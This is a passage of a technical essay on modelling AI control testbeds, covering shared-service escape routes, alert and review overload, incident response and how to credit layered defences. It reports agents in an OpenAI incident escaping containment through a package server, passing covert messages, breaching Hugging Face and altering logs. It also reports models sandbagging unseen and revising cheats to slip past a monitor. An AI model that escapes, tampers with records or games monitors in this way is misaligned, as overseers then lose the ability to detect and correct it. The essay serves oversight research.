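SecurityWeek describes OpenAI's aim as a network in which compromising one workload is not enough to reach the internet or internal systems, so an attack would need at least two failures. Two network layers achieve this only if both cover the supporting services, as the example with the second firewall showed. The layers also have to fail independently, since one shared mistake could open both.

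OpenAI says that the security work brought great cost and delays, and that it reviewed each research task individually to decide whether the task could safely run again.

A second transitive path appeared on September 20. By then, OpenAI's frontier models trained in what the company calls an offline world, a stored copy of parts of the web that the models can search and browse. A misconfigured name-lookup service, which finds the network addresses of other computers, gave a model limited access to the real internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers and restricted lookups to approved names and types of request. A builder might leave name lookup out of an attack graph partly because few people would think of it as an internet connection.

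OpenAI paused frontier training after this incident and resumed it on October 1, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). It described the new arrangement later that month in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep their browsers and coding tools but have no live internet access, and may communicate only with authorized agents.

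The environment still has some connections to outside networks because staff need them to run and monitor the experiments. OpenAI also had teams of its most capable agents look for weaknesses. They found ways out of virtual machines and a way for separate agents to communicate through shared processor hardware. OpenAI says they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect, and Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

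### Shared services to put in a testbed

A testbed can't reproduce every service in a research environment. The incident suggests including a service if it can reach something the agent cannot, or if other agents or later runs use what the agent leaves there. The testbed can usually omit other services.

| Service or link | What it permits | Settings to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Package server | Agents download libraries | With or without internet access; users kept apart or not |
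| Credential for shared services | Agents identify themselves | One for each run or one for all |
| Name-lookup service | Programs find other computers | Approved names only, or queries passed outside |
| Web cache | Agents read web pages | Stored pages only, or live pages as well |
| Files that outlast a run | Later runs reuse downloads and results | Deleted or kept between runs |
| Management and monitoring connections | Staff supervise the workspace | Reachable from the workspace or not |

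The package server and the credential are the best places to start because they affect several attack goals and are fairly easy to build. The server should also keep its own record of who requested and stored what.

To study how runs affect each other, researchers have to run some agents at the same time and others in sequence, without resetting the shared services between runs. They should also run isolated trials for comparison. If harm is more common in the connected trials, researchers can attribute the difference to the connections. An attack goal such as "leave instructions that change what a later agent does" would directly test whether one run can affect another.

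If 20 agents share a server and one of them finds a way to misuse it, the others may all benefit, so their results are not 20 independent observations. Researchers should treat the whole group as one trial and repeat it with a fresh server. Because this takes more agent runs, it makes sense to reserve linked runs for the goals where a shared service could matter.

For the same reason, the testbed should determine once for the whole group, not for each run, whether a simulated shared server has a flaw.

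The simulated package server should contain only software that researchers loaded beforehand. If it downloads libraries from the real internet during a run, the experiment has the same indirect path to the internet that OpenAI's had. Researchers should therefore draw a second attack graph for the outer boundary, with the real network as the goal. This graph should include every service the testbed uses to install software, look up names or send results to staff.

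## Modeling logs, code review and incident response

A firewall blocks a forbidden connection as soon as an agent attempts it, but a log prevents harm only if someone reads it in time and steps in. Code review and incident response also depend on people, who have limited hours and make mistakes. To model these controls, a testbed needs to simulate the passage of time and a staff with limited capacity.

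### From log entry to intervention

Suppose an agent starts copying customer records at noon. The log has to record the copying, a monitor has to flag it, a member of staff has to read the alert, and someone has to cut off the agent's access. The company prevents the theft only if all of this happens before the records have left:

t(record) + t(flag) + t(wait) + t(read) + t(act) < t(harm)

Here t(wait) is the time an alert spends in a queue, and t(harm) is the time from the agent's first suspicious action to the completed harm. If the five steps take 1, 30, 45, 10 and 4 minutes, staff step in after 90 minutes, which is soon enough to stop a two-hour theft but not a 20-minute one.

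Any of the stages can also fail altogether:

P(prevented) = P(recorded) × P(flagged) × P(read) × P(right decision) × P(in time)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having worked. A testbed that counts every flagged attack as stopped implicitly sets the last three probabilities to 1.

The first factor depends on keeping the log out of the agent's reach. OpenAI reports that the models in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to alter their own outputs or message logs. None of the attempts OpenAI saw changed the logs its graders and monitors use.

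Researchers can test these delays without waiting in real time by letting an attack run to the end, recording the time of each step and calculating whether a given response would have come before the harm. They can use the same runs to test a delay of ten minutes or ten hours. This works only if the agent has no warning of the response, because an agent that loses one credential may change its plan, and a recorded run can't show that. Researchers also need to adjust the times if the agent runs faster in the testbed than it would at the company.

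A late response still has some value, because staff can find out what happened and prevent a repeat. The testbed should score this separately from preventing the original incident.

### More alerts for the same readers

In an invented example, a company runs 50,000 agent sessions a day. Its monitor raises 100 alerts, and staff can read 10 of them. One session is an attack, and the monitor flags 80% of attacks. If staff pick alerts at random, the chance that they read the one about the attack is 80% × 10/100, or 8%.

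The company then lowers the alarm threshold. The monitor now flags 95% of attacks but raises 500 alerts a day.

| Setup | Attacks flagged | Alerts per day | Alerts read | Chance that staff read the attack's alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 100 | 10 | 8% |
| Lower threshold | 95% | 500 | 10 | 1.9% |
| Twice the reading capacity | 80% | 100 | 20 | 16% |
| Lower threshold, five times the capacity | 95% | 500 | 50 | 9.5% |

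The more sensitive monitor has made the company less safe. Even with five times the staff time, the result is only slightly better than at the start.

Staff would probably read the highest-scoring alerts first. Suppose the attack ranks among the top 10 in 40% of cases. Lowering the threshold adds only lower-scoring alerts, so that figure stays at 40% and the extra alerts make no difference. The testbed therefore has to record the monitor's ranking of each attack, as well as whether the attack crossed the threshold.

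Reading alerts in order of arrival would be much worse. The backlog would grow by 90 a day, so after 30 days a new alert would wait 270 days behind 2,700 others.

Olmo and colleagues used an audit budget of 5%, which at this company would mean auditing 2,500 sessions a day, but staff can read only 10. Security controls can also add to the load. If the company's agents were refused as often as those under Boundary-Bench's strictest policy, an alert for every session with a refusal would produce more than 16,000 alerts a day.

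### The source of the 30-minute delay

Carlucci and colleagues model a generic AI developer with a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an interaction and human review, and a small team that reads tens of cases a week. According to their notes on sources, the delay comes from an OpenAI post from March 2026, and the volume, about 30 summaries a week, comes from Anthropic's April 2026 risk update. OpenAI had about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations over five months, or six to seven a day, according to the same notes. A testbed that combines the 30-minute delay with the 30 weekly summaries therefore doesn't describe either company.

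It is also unclear whether the 30 minutes cover human audit or only automated monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues assign the delay to human audit in their table of controls, but in their source notes they list it among the features of OpenAI's automated monitor. If it belongs to the monitor, human audit would take additional time.

The starting point of the delay matters even more. The delay runs from the end of an interaction, and according to the study, both companies review sessions after they finish. Some agents work on one task for a whole day. If an agent does harm one hour into an eight-hour session, a review 30 minutes after the session comes seven and a half hours after the harm. Builders should test both readings, measuring the delay from each action and from the end of the session.

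The volume makes the invented example look generous, since 30 summaries a week is only about four a day. But a second automated stage filters and condenses the alerts first, so one summary may cover more than one alert.

Carlucci and colleagues describe how staff can correctly decide to shut down an agent, but only after it has produced something dangerous, because the warning reached them late or the organization was slow to decide. The study has no data on how often this happens.

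### The alerts in the OpenAI incident

OpenAI had several warnings before it connected its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face:

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents with forbidden internet access | No response reported |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to the ExploitGym test | Let the run continue |
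| July 5 | After the package server failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | The security tool flagged unusual requests linked to the server's accounts | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Files from the agents' activity contained Hugging Face credentials | Contacted Hugging Face, whose own evidence matched |

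On June 27, recording, flagging and reading all worked. Responders knew that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A faster monitor would have made no difference at this point, because the breach did not begin until two weeks later.

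Staff acted on July 5, but they treated the incident mainly as a compromised server. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. The agents were online again by July 8.

The July 19 alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's network that was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. It came six days after that attack had ended and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The activity inside OpenAI's network continued during the response. The tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, agents read the 956 stored secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

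Shutting everything down took even longer. By July 23, staff reported that they had stopped all workloads using that family of models, but they later found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. A testbed in which one command instantly stops every agent would make shutdown unrealistically easy.

### OpenAI's response targets

In its August report, OpenAI set new targets for responding to its monitors, which examine agents' reasoning as well as their actions:

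- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.
- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment.
- If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false, they should pause the activity.

The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers. If staff took the full time allowed by both targets, a pause would come about an hour after the activity surfaced. On July 19, that would have been in time to stop the agents from reading the secrets, if the alert counted as severe. The report doesn't cover how often staff meet these targets.

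The new default may matter more than the speed. On June 27, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the alert was false to keep it going. But every unresolved false alarm would then interrupt research, which could push staff to dismiss alerts too quickly. Researchers can compare the two defaults in a testbed and count how many honest runs each one interrupts.

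OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate after the incident, when it already knew the details, and gave no false-alarm rate. The estimate covers only whether the team would have been paged, not how it would have responded, and the June 27 alert had also reached people.

A simulated responder therefore needs more than a delay. The builder has to decide:

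- how likely the responder is to stop a real attack, and an honest run;
- what happens if the responder is unsure or doesn't answer;
- whether a stop covers one agent, every run of the test or the shared server as well;
- what has to be true before work resumes.

The final setting would have mattered in July, when tests resumed two days after the server came down. Carlucci and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model, so there is little reason to assume they always find the cause.

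### Code review as a gate

An agent keeps working while an alert sits unread, but a proposed code change normally waits for its reviewer, so overload affects code review differently. If a reviewer has two hours a day and 12 changes to read, each gets ten minutes. With 24 changes, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each or leave half of them waiting. The company can also let some changes skip human review. Simulating a reviewer with unlimited time and a fixed error rate would leave out the rushed reviews, delays and skipped reviews that overload can cause.

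*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked staff to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical change grew from 35 to 61 lines.

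| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

A careful reviewer may approve good code without comment, so a lack of comments doesn't prove carelessness. Reviewers also didn't simply approve whatever the AI wrote. AI-written changes were about as likely to get human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they took about 20% longer to pass it.

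The company did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. These measures would also miss successful sabotage, because nobody reverses a change that seems to work.

This was one company that was unusually keen on AI and was not a frontier developer. Human coverage may be higher at Anthropic, at least for model development and infrastructure code.

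Adding AI reviewers may not reduce the pressure on human reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Of the 322 who answered a question about how their reviews had changed, 71% said they now focused more on things like design and intent. A testbed could therefore give its reviewer separate error rates for changes with the wrong purpose and changes with small faults.

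Coverage and errors combine as follows:

P(harmful change gets through) = P(no review) + P(review) × P(reviewer misses it)

Suppose human reviewers miss 40% of the harmful changes they review (an invented figure). At the company's original human coverage of 89%, 47% of harmful changes get through. At 68% coverage, 59% do. If the heavier load also raises the miss rate to 60%, 73% get through. These figures leave out whatever the AI reviewers would catch, and they apply only if harmful changes are as likely as others to get a human review.

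### Missing a defect and letting it pass

The miss rate is the hardest number to estimate. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) found 614 security defects that participants had identified during review in two open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt. Because the count includes only defects that someone noticed, it can't show how many were missed.

It does show that reviewers can identify a defect without recommending a fix. They identified 539 of the 614, but in 210 of those cases they didn't say what the developer should do next, and in another 39 they suggested ignoring the problem.

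AI reviewers can be inconsistent in a similar way. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model at a high effort setting accepted 28 wrong patches, even though its reviews named the defect in 16 of them. The study didn't establish why. Perhaps the model treated the behavior in question as outside the task's requirements.

A simulated reviewer should therefore have one probability of noticing a problem and another of rejecting the change once it has noticed. If it notices 70% of harmful changes and rejects 60% of those, it stops only 42%. Even good data on how reviewers handle ordinary mistakes would probably overstate their performance against an agent that is trying to make harmful code look innocent.

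Carlucci and colleagues suspect that the agent's explanation also influences reviewers, who may check the code against the stated purpose instead of judging it independently. They infer this from how the work is organized. Researchers could test it by showing the explanation to only half the reviewers.

### Undoing a change

Some reviewers can also reverse a change after it has been merged into the company's code. This restores the old program but doesn't undo what the new one did in the meantime. In the billing example, staff can correct a fix that undercharges a customer at any time before the monthly bills go out. If the fix instead sends customer records to an outside computer, they must reverse it before the program's next nightly run.

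The timing condition applies here too, with time measured from when the change takes effect. The builder should specify who may reverse a change, how long that takes and whether the reversal also removes any accounts or files that the change created.

Carlucci and colleagues point out that the monitor's score may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the code. A testbed can compare this arrangement with one that holds each change until the score is ready. If the 30-minute figure applies to the monitor and the session has ended, the hold would delay each change by about half an hour, which seems worthwhile for code that could do irreversible damage.

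### Rules, simulated reviewers and real staff

The simplest way to simulate a person is with a fixed rule, such as "after 20 minutes, reject 60% of harmful changes and 5% of honest ones". Researchers can repeat it exactly and vary one number at a time, which makes it good for studying delays and staffing. But the rule ignores what the code contains beyond whether the change is harmful, so it rejects clumsy and subtle attacks equally often, and the red team gains nothing by writing a better attack.

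An AI model in the role of reviewer responds to the content, though it may not respond as staff would. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) gave ChatGPT 179 code changes on which human reviewers had suggested improvements. ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions the humans had made. It also raised many points that they had not, and about 40% of those were meaningful. This suggests that a model can be useful as an extra reviewer but imitates a human reviewer poorly. The study covered code quality in general, so the overlap on deliberate sabotage could be higher or lower. If the simulated reviewer and the monitor use the same model, they may also miss the same attacks.

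Measuring how people perform requires a trial with many real staff. *Less is More* (2022), an experiment on finding vulnerabilities during code review, had 150 valid participants. Small trials give imprecise estimates. If staff miss 15 of 50 harmful changes, the estimated miss rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%. People who know they are in a test may also look harder than usual, especially if every second change is an attack. Hiding a few harmful changes in a normal day's work and keeping the usual deadlines would be more realistic.

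For most testbeds, a fixed rule with a range of error rates is the sensible starting point. If the safety score barely changes when the miss rate goes from 20% to 60%, a staff trial isn't worth the expense. If it changes a lot, researchers should run the trial and use the results to set the rule. They can also give the same changes to a simulated reviewer and use that reviewer more widely only if its decisions are close to the staff's.

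## How much credit each layer should receive

Every control in a testbed has a failure rate, which researchers have either measured or assumed. Estimating the risk at a company means combining these rates and deciding how much security credit each control should receive, which is the reduction in estimated risk attributed to that control. Companies use several controls so that a single failure doesn't cause harm, an approach security engineers call defense in depth. How much credit the second and third controls should receive depends on how often they fail at the same time as the first.

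### When to multiply failure rates

Suppose an attack has to get past two controls, and each fails 5% of the time. The obvious estimate is 5% × 5% = 0.25%, or one attack in 400. This is right only if the controls are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes failure of the other neither more nor less likely. The rule that always holds uses a conditional failure rate:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

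Controls can fail together even if they share no software or staff, because some attacks are more skilled than others. Suppose one attack in ten is skilled, and each control independently misses half of the skilled attacks and catches all the others. Each control then misses 5% of attacks overall, as before, but 2.5% of attacks get past both. That is ten times the 0.25% we would get by multiplying the two miss rates.

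A high coverage figure can fail to show how likely a monitor is to be running when something goes wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that OpenAI had reported monitoring 99.9% of traffic, yet its monitors of model reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face incident.

In a testbed, the remedy is to measure the second control on the attacks that got past the first. If 30 of 600 attacks get past the sandbox and the monitor misses 18 of those 30, the monitor's relevant miss rate is 60%, however well it does on the other 570.

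### Failures with a common cause

A common-cause failure is the failure of several controls for one shared reason. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. In its simplest form, two controls have the same failure rate, f, and a share of those failures, β, has a common cause that disables both. The rest occur independently:

P(both fail) = βf + ((1−β)f)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both controls happen to fail separately. With f = 0.05:

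| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | P(both fail) | P(second fails, given that the first has failed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.0070 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.0256 | 51% |

Even when only a tenth of failures have a common cause (β = 0.1), both controls fail together nearly three times as often as the product of their individual failure rates. Adding a third control with the same weakness lowers the chance that everything fails only from 0.0070 to 0.0051, because the shared failure disables all three. Removing the common cause from the original two controls would lower it to 0.0020.

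The model is more useful for seeing how much independence matters than for producing an estimate. Engineers can estimate β for pumps or valves from records of past breakdowns, but AI developers have no comparable records of failed safeguards. The model also assumes that failures are accidental. An agent looking for a shared weakness may find it far more often than it would turn up by accident.

A testbed builder can at least look for dependencies that the layers share. The log is an obvious one, since monitors, auditors and incident responders may all rely on it, and if it is wrong, a second reader adds little protection. According to *Embedded Assessments*, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity in the Hugging Face incident was missing from the transcripts, because containers had reset or runs had ended early. They also found signs of falsified records in roughly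 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use, unless the two accounts refer to different records.

Readable reasoning is another shared dependency. *Embedded Assessments* cites a METR result in which letting monitors read an agent's reasoning raised average catch rates from 52% to 80%. If a new model's reasoning became uninformative, the average miss rate would rise from 20% to 48%, and every monitor that relied on reasoning would get worse at once. The paper also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 both at controlling its written reasoning and at completing tasks without it.

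In its incident report, OpenAI concludes that each security objective needs several overlapping and independent controls, and that nobody should assume any one of them is fully robust. It adds that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. Controls can therefore become less independent without anyone intending it. Carlucci and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their analysis of routine work at a generic developer. Because of these changes, an estimate of β may be too low a few months after it is made.

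### A test with four conditions

Researchers can measure how two layers interact without knowing why they fail together. They run the same attack goals under four conditions, with neither layer, with only the security controls, with only the control protocol, and with both. In an invented example, the results are:

| | No protocol | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **No security controls** | 40% harm | 8% harm |
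| **Security controls** | 10% harm | 5% harm |

Alone, the security controls reduce harm to a quarter of its original level and the protocol reduces it to a fifth. If the layers were independent, the combined rate would be:

40% × 1/4 × 1/5 = 2%

The measured rate is 5%, two and a half times the predicted 2%. The protocol removes 80% of harm on its own but only 50% when the security controls are already in place, probably because they have already stopped many of the attacks it would have caught. Likewise, the security controls remove 75% of harm on their own but only 37.5% when the protocol is already in place.

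The two layers together remove 35 percentage points of harm, but there is no single correct way to divide the credit. If the company adds the protocol first, the protocol gets credit for 32 points and security for 3. If it adds security first, security gets 30 and the protocol 5. Averaging the two orders gives 18.5 points to the protocol and 16.5 to security. Game theorists call this division the Shapley value, and it is fair in the sense that neither layer's credit depends on which was added first.

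The average is the wrong number for most decisions, because the gain from adding a layer depends on what is already in place. A company that has the security controls and is considering the protocol should expect a gain of 5 points. If it has the protocol and is deciding whether tighter permissions are worth the lost productivity, it should expect a gain of 3. Publishing all four rates lets readers make the comparison that fits their situation.

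The test is only fair if the red team can adapt to each condition. The firewall may block an attack prepared for the open workplace, which would make security look better than it is. Researchers should also keep goals that the security controls make impossible and score them as prevented, because otherwise security would get no credit for preventing them.

The fourth condition needs the most runs because harm is rarest there. Five harms in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%, which includes the 2% expected under independence. Ten harms in 200 runs narrow the range to between 2.4% and 9.0%, which just excludes 2%, though that prediction is also uncertain.

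Each additional control doubles the number of conditions. Testing every combination of five controls would take 32, so most teams will have to test some controls as a group. They could also start with every control on and remove one at a time, which takes six conditions for five controls. This shows what each control adds to the full set, but it can miss overlaps. If two controls stop the same attack, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless.

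### Layers that reinforce each other

Layers can also do better together than the product predicts. Suppose an agent can steal the customer records in 20 minutes, and staff need 90 minutes to respond to a monitor's alert. The monitor alone prevents no thefts because staff arrive too late. A limit on how fast data can leave the network stretches the theft to two hours, but without the monitor the theft still finishes. With both, staff can stop any theft that the monitor flags and they judge correctly.

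If thefts succeed in 40% of runs in the first three conditions and 10% in the last, the product predicts 40%, four times the true rate. A team that tested each control only on its own would give neither any credit, and might remove both.

Refused requests can have a similar effect by giving a monitor evidence it would otherwise lack. Whether this outweighs the overlap between layers is hard to guess in advance, but it can be measured by dividing the harm rate with both layers by the rate that the product predicts. The ratio is above 1 when the layers overlap, as in the first example (2.5), and below 1 when they reinforce each other, as in this one (0.25).

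### What it means to see no failures

A good set of controls may cause a different problem, because the red team never succeeds. If the true harm rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A hundred runs without harm show that the rate of harm is probably below 3%, not that it is zero. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% takes 300 runs without harm, and showing that it is probably below 0.1% takes 3,000.

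This reasoning works for random failures, but an attacker chooses what to try. Suppose the red team has 30 attack strategies and tries each one ten times without success. The 300 runs bound the average success rate at 1%, but ten failures of any one strategy are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. An agent that picked the best strategy could therefore succeed much more often than the average. The runs also provide no evidence about strategies the red team never thought of.

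The effect can be large. *Embedded Assessments* reports that the monitor Anthropic uses during training reliably detected about 90% of the known ways of cheating it was tested on. When a model could revise the detected cheats repeatedly with feedback, about 40% of those tested fell below the threshold for severity. Anthropic concluded that the monitor withstands a single attempt at disguise but not persistent revision. It also considers the second test unrealistically hard, which is reasonable if real agents never see how the monitor responds. The second test may be more realistic for a workplace where agents share information or where refusals reveal the limits.

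The credit a layer receives should also account for repeated attempts. An attack with a 1% chance of success will succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts about 63% of the time. If one agent passes its discovery to others, as happened through the shared package server at OpenAI, the 1% figure no longer applies to later attempts.

The attacking model also might not be trying. *Embedded Assessments* reports that OpenAI found Astra could, when prompted, deliberately underperform on tests in ways that even specialized monitors missed. OpenAI has also published examples of models reasoning about how an evaluation would grade them, and warns that such reasoning could complicate oversight. Failed attacks are better evidence that the controls work if the same model succeeds when researchers switch the controls off, which the four-condition test checks.

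### No credit, partial credit or full credit

Someone estimating the risk at a real company has to decide how far to trust its conventional security. Giving it no credit means using the protocol-only rate from the four-condition test, which is 8% in the invented example. Full credit means using the rate with both layers, 5%. Partial credit falls between the two and depends on how often the security controls are missing or broken. If that is 10% of the time:

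P(harm) = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 8% = 5.3%

Some argue for giving security layers no credit because conventional security has failed badly in recent incidents, and because a protocol should not depend on settings its designers don't control. Giving no credit is also simple. But it isn't always cautious, because a testbed without security may leave out attacks through shared services. It also makes a careful company look no safer than a careless one, which gives neither a reason to improve its controls.

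Giving a layer full credit means modeling the company as its security team intends it to be. That can be appropriate when the control is the absence of something, such as a connection between the agent's network and the one holding customer records, because there isn't much to misconfigure. For most other controls, full credit assumes that the settings are right, that they apply to every agent and that nobody has changed them since the test. The second assumption can fail, since Anthropic says that it sandboxes only some of its internal agents.

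Partial credit is the best default, but the simple average above hides two problems. The first is that an outage may affect the protocol too. Suppose both layers work 90% of the time, security alone is down 8% of the time, and a shared fault disables both for the remaining 2%:

P(harm) = 0.9 × 5% + 0.08 × 8% + 0.02 × 40% = 5.9%

The 2% of the time when everything is down contributes more harm than the 8% when only security is down.

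An agent may also be able to tell when the security controls are off, or arrange to work from an account they don't cover, and wait to act until the controls don't apply to it. If so, whether there are any gaps in protection matters much more than the share of time or agents they affect, and the rate moves back toward 8%. A control should get little credit if the agent can find or create exceptions to it.

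In this example, the estimate stays between 5% and 8% as long as the protocol works, so a company that would accept 8% doesn't need to decide how much credit to give security. If the limit were 6%, the deployment would be acceptable only with credit for security, so the company would need to examine the evidence for that credit closely.

### Whether there is enough data for numbers

Carlucci and colleagues doubt that anyone can put a number on the risk of losing control of AI. The usual method divides a threat into steps, gives each step a probability and combines the probabilities. They accept that this can work for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, where analysts have a standard catalog of attack steps and decades of data on real attackers. They argue that every stage of the method fails for loss of control, because there is no established way to divide the threat into steps, no catastrophic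 case has occurred, and tests of how inclined a model is to cause harm are too immature to use.

They also reject fault trees and similar methods, which trace accidents to the failure of particular parts. In their view, a system can become dangerous through the interaction of parts that all work as designed, and there may be no clear event that starts the process.

There seems to be no published reply to this argument, but several replies are possible. The first is that a control testbed estimates something narrower, the rate of harm if the agent attacks. This estimate doesn't require a history of catastrophes or the probability that a model will attack, so readers who disagree about how likely attacks are can use the same figure.

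Comparisons require even less accuracy. Researchers can tell whether a second reviewer reduces harm more than a second firewall even if both absolute rates are wrong, provided that the errors affect them about equally. They can also ask how high a failure rate would have to be before the company should change its plans. If that threshold is far above any plausible rate, they don't need a precise estimate.

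A company that deploys an agent has already judged the risk acceptable. Writing that judgement down as a range, with reasons, at least lets others dispute it.

These replies don't fully answer the objection. A testbed's harm rate still depends on a list of attack goals, and nobody knows what share of the real danger the list covers. The four-condition test measures some interactions between layers, but only those that appear within a run. If real reviewers gradually become less careful because they trust the monitor, a simulated reviewer with a fixed error rate won't reproduce that change. The objection therefore succeeds against any claim such as "the chance of catastrophe this year is 0.3%", but it is much weaker against a claim such as "in this testbed, against this red team, the protocol halved the harm that remained after the security controls".

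Most of the disagreement disappears if researchers keep the two kinds of evidence separate. Carlucci and colleagues want developers to supplement tests of models with an analysis of the whole system, and to keep checking that controls work. Such an analysis can reveal the shared dependencies that researchers should then try to measure in a testbed.

### How developers assign credit in practice

AI companies' public documents contain few numbers for individual layers. For example, Anthropic gave its blocking measures and monitoring a single verbal rating in April 2026. Rating them together avoids having to divide credit between them, but readers can't tell which control the rating depends on or how much protection would remain if one failed.

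The figures Anthropic does give cover only part of a layer. *Embedded Assessments* says the company has reported catch rates above 80% for its monitors. It also says Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the later stages, in which a model summarizes the flagged cases and people review them, and sometimes changes its filters without measuring how many true cases they now discard. An alert helps only if it survives those stages, so a monitor that catches 80% of cases could lead to intervention in anywhere from none to 80% of them. The monitoring pipeline as a whole therefore shouldn't get credit for 80%.

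OpenAI has turned to safety cases, which are structured arguments, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case is useful for deciding how much credit each layer should receive because its writers have to state what each layer contributes and what would show that the claim is wrong.

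On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that ask for such a case before training a frontier model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the case has three parts:

- alignment training, including penalties for exploiting flaws in a task;
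- containment, which OpenAI wants teams to test by having models from current training runs attack the sandboxes and every service they can touch;
- monitoring, with transcripts that nobody can alter and alerts that can pause a run.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should review the safety case and that each should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected training should stop automatically. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

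Neither report gives a number for any of the three parts or a rule for combining them. This matters for the vetoes, for example, because all three managers read the same document, so their chances of missing a flaw can't simply be multiplied. If each has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, multiplying gives a 2.7% chance that all three miss it, but the chance is much closer to 100% if the document's writers didn't know about the flaw. Three vetoes protect against a reviewer who is careless or under pressure, but much less against missing evidence.

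OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to agents working inside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi is unsure the proposal would be enough but thinks it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

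OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's processes now include safety cases. It also says that OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Once employees or customers use the model, it needs broader access, so alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access.

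Judging the layers together is sensible, since an attacker would face them together. The shift toward relying on alignment is harder to reconcile with AI control, in which alignment training gets no credit. A deployment that relies more on alignment therefore needs stronger evidence from its other layers. A company may reasonably give alignment some credit in its overall risk estimate, but it should also show the estimate without that credit.

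### OpenAI's comparison with its production setup

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether the setup around a model changes how often it attacks systems outside its task. It built an evaluation from ExploitGym, the hacking test involved in the incident. The evaluation compared OpenAI's short, generic instructions for research models with the longer instructions and harness used in production, where the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. In preliminary experiments, the production setup could reduce the tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its original level.

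A hundredfold reduction from such a simple change would be remarkable, and it suggests that a testbed with a bare research setup could greatly exaggerate how often an ordinary agent misbehaves. But the result is a poor basis for security credit, for several reasons.

OpenAI gives only the relative change, so the new rate could be just under 0.5% if the original was 50%, or below 0.02% if it was 2%. The report also omits the number of runs, and measuring a small rate takes many. To show that a rate had fallen from 20% to below 0.2%, researchers would need about 1,500 runs without a single case. It is also unclear whether "can drop" refers to a typical result or the best of several.

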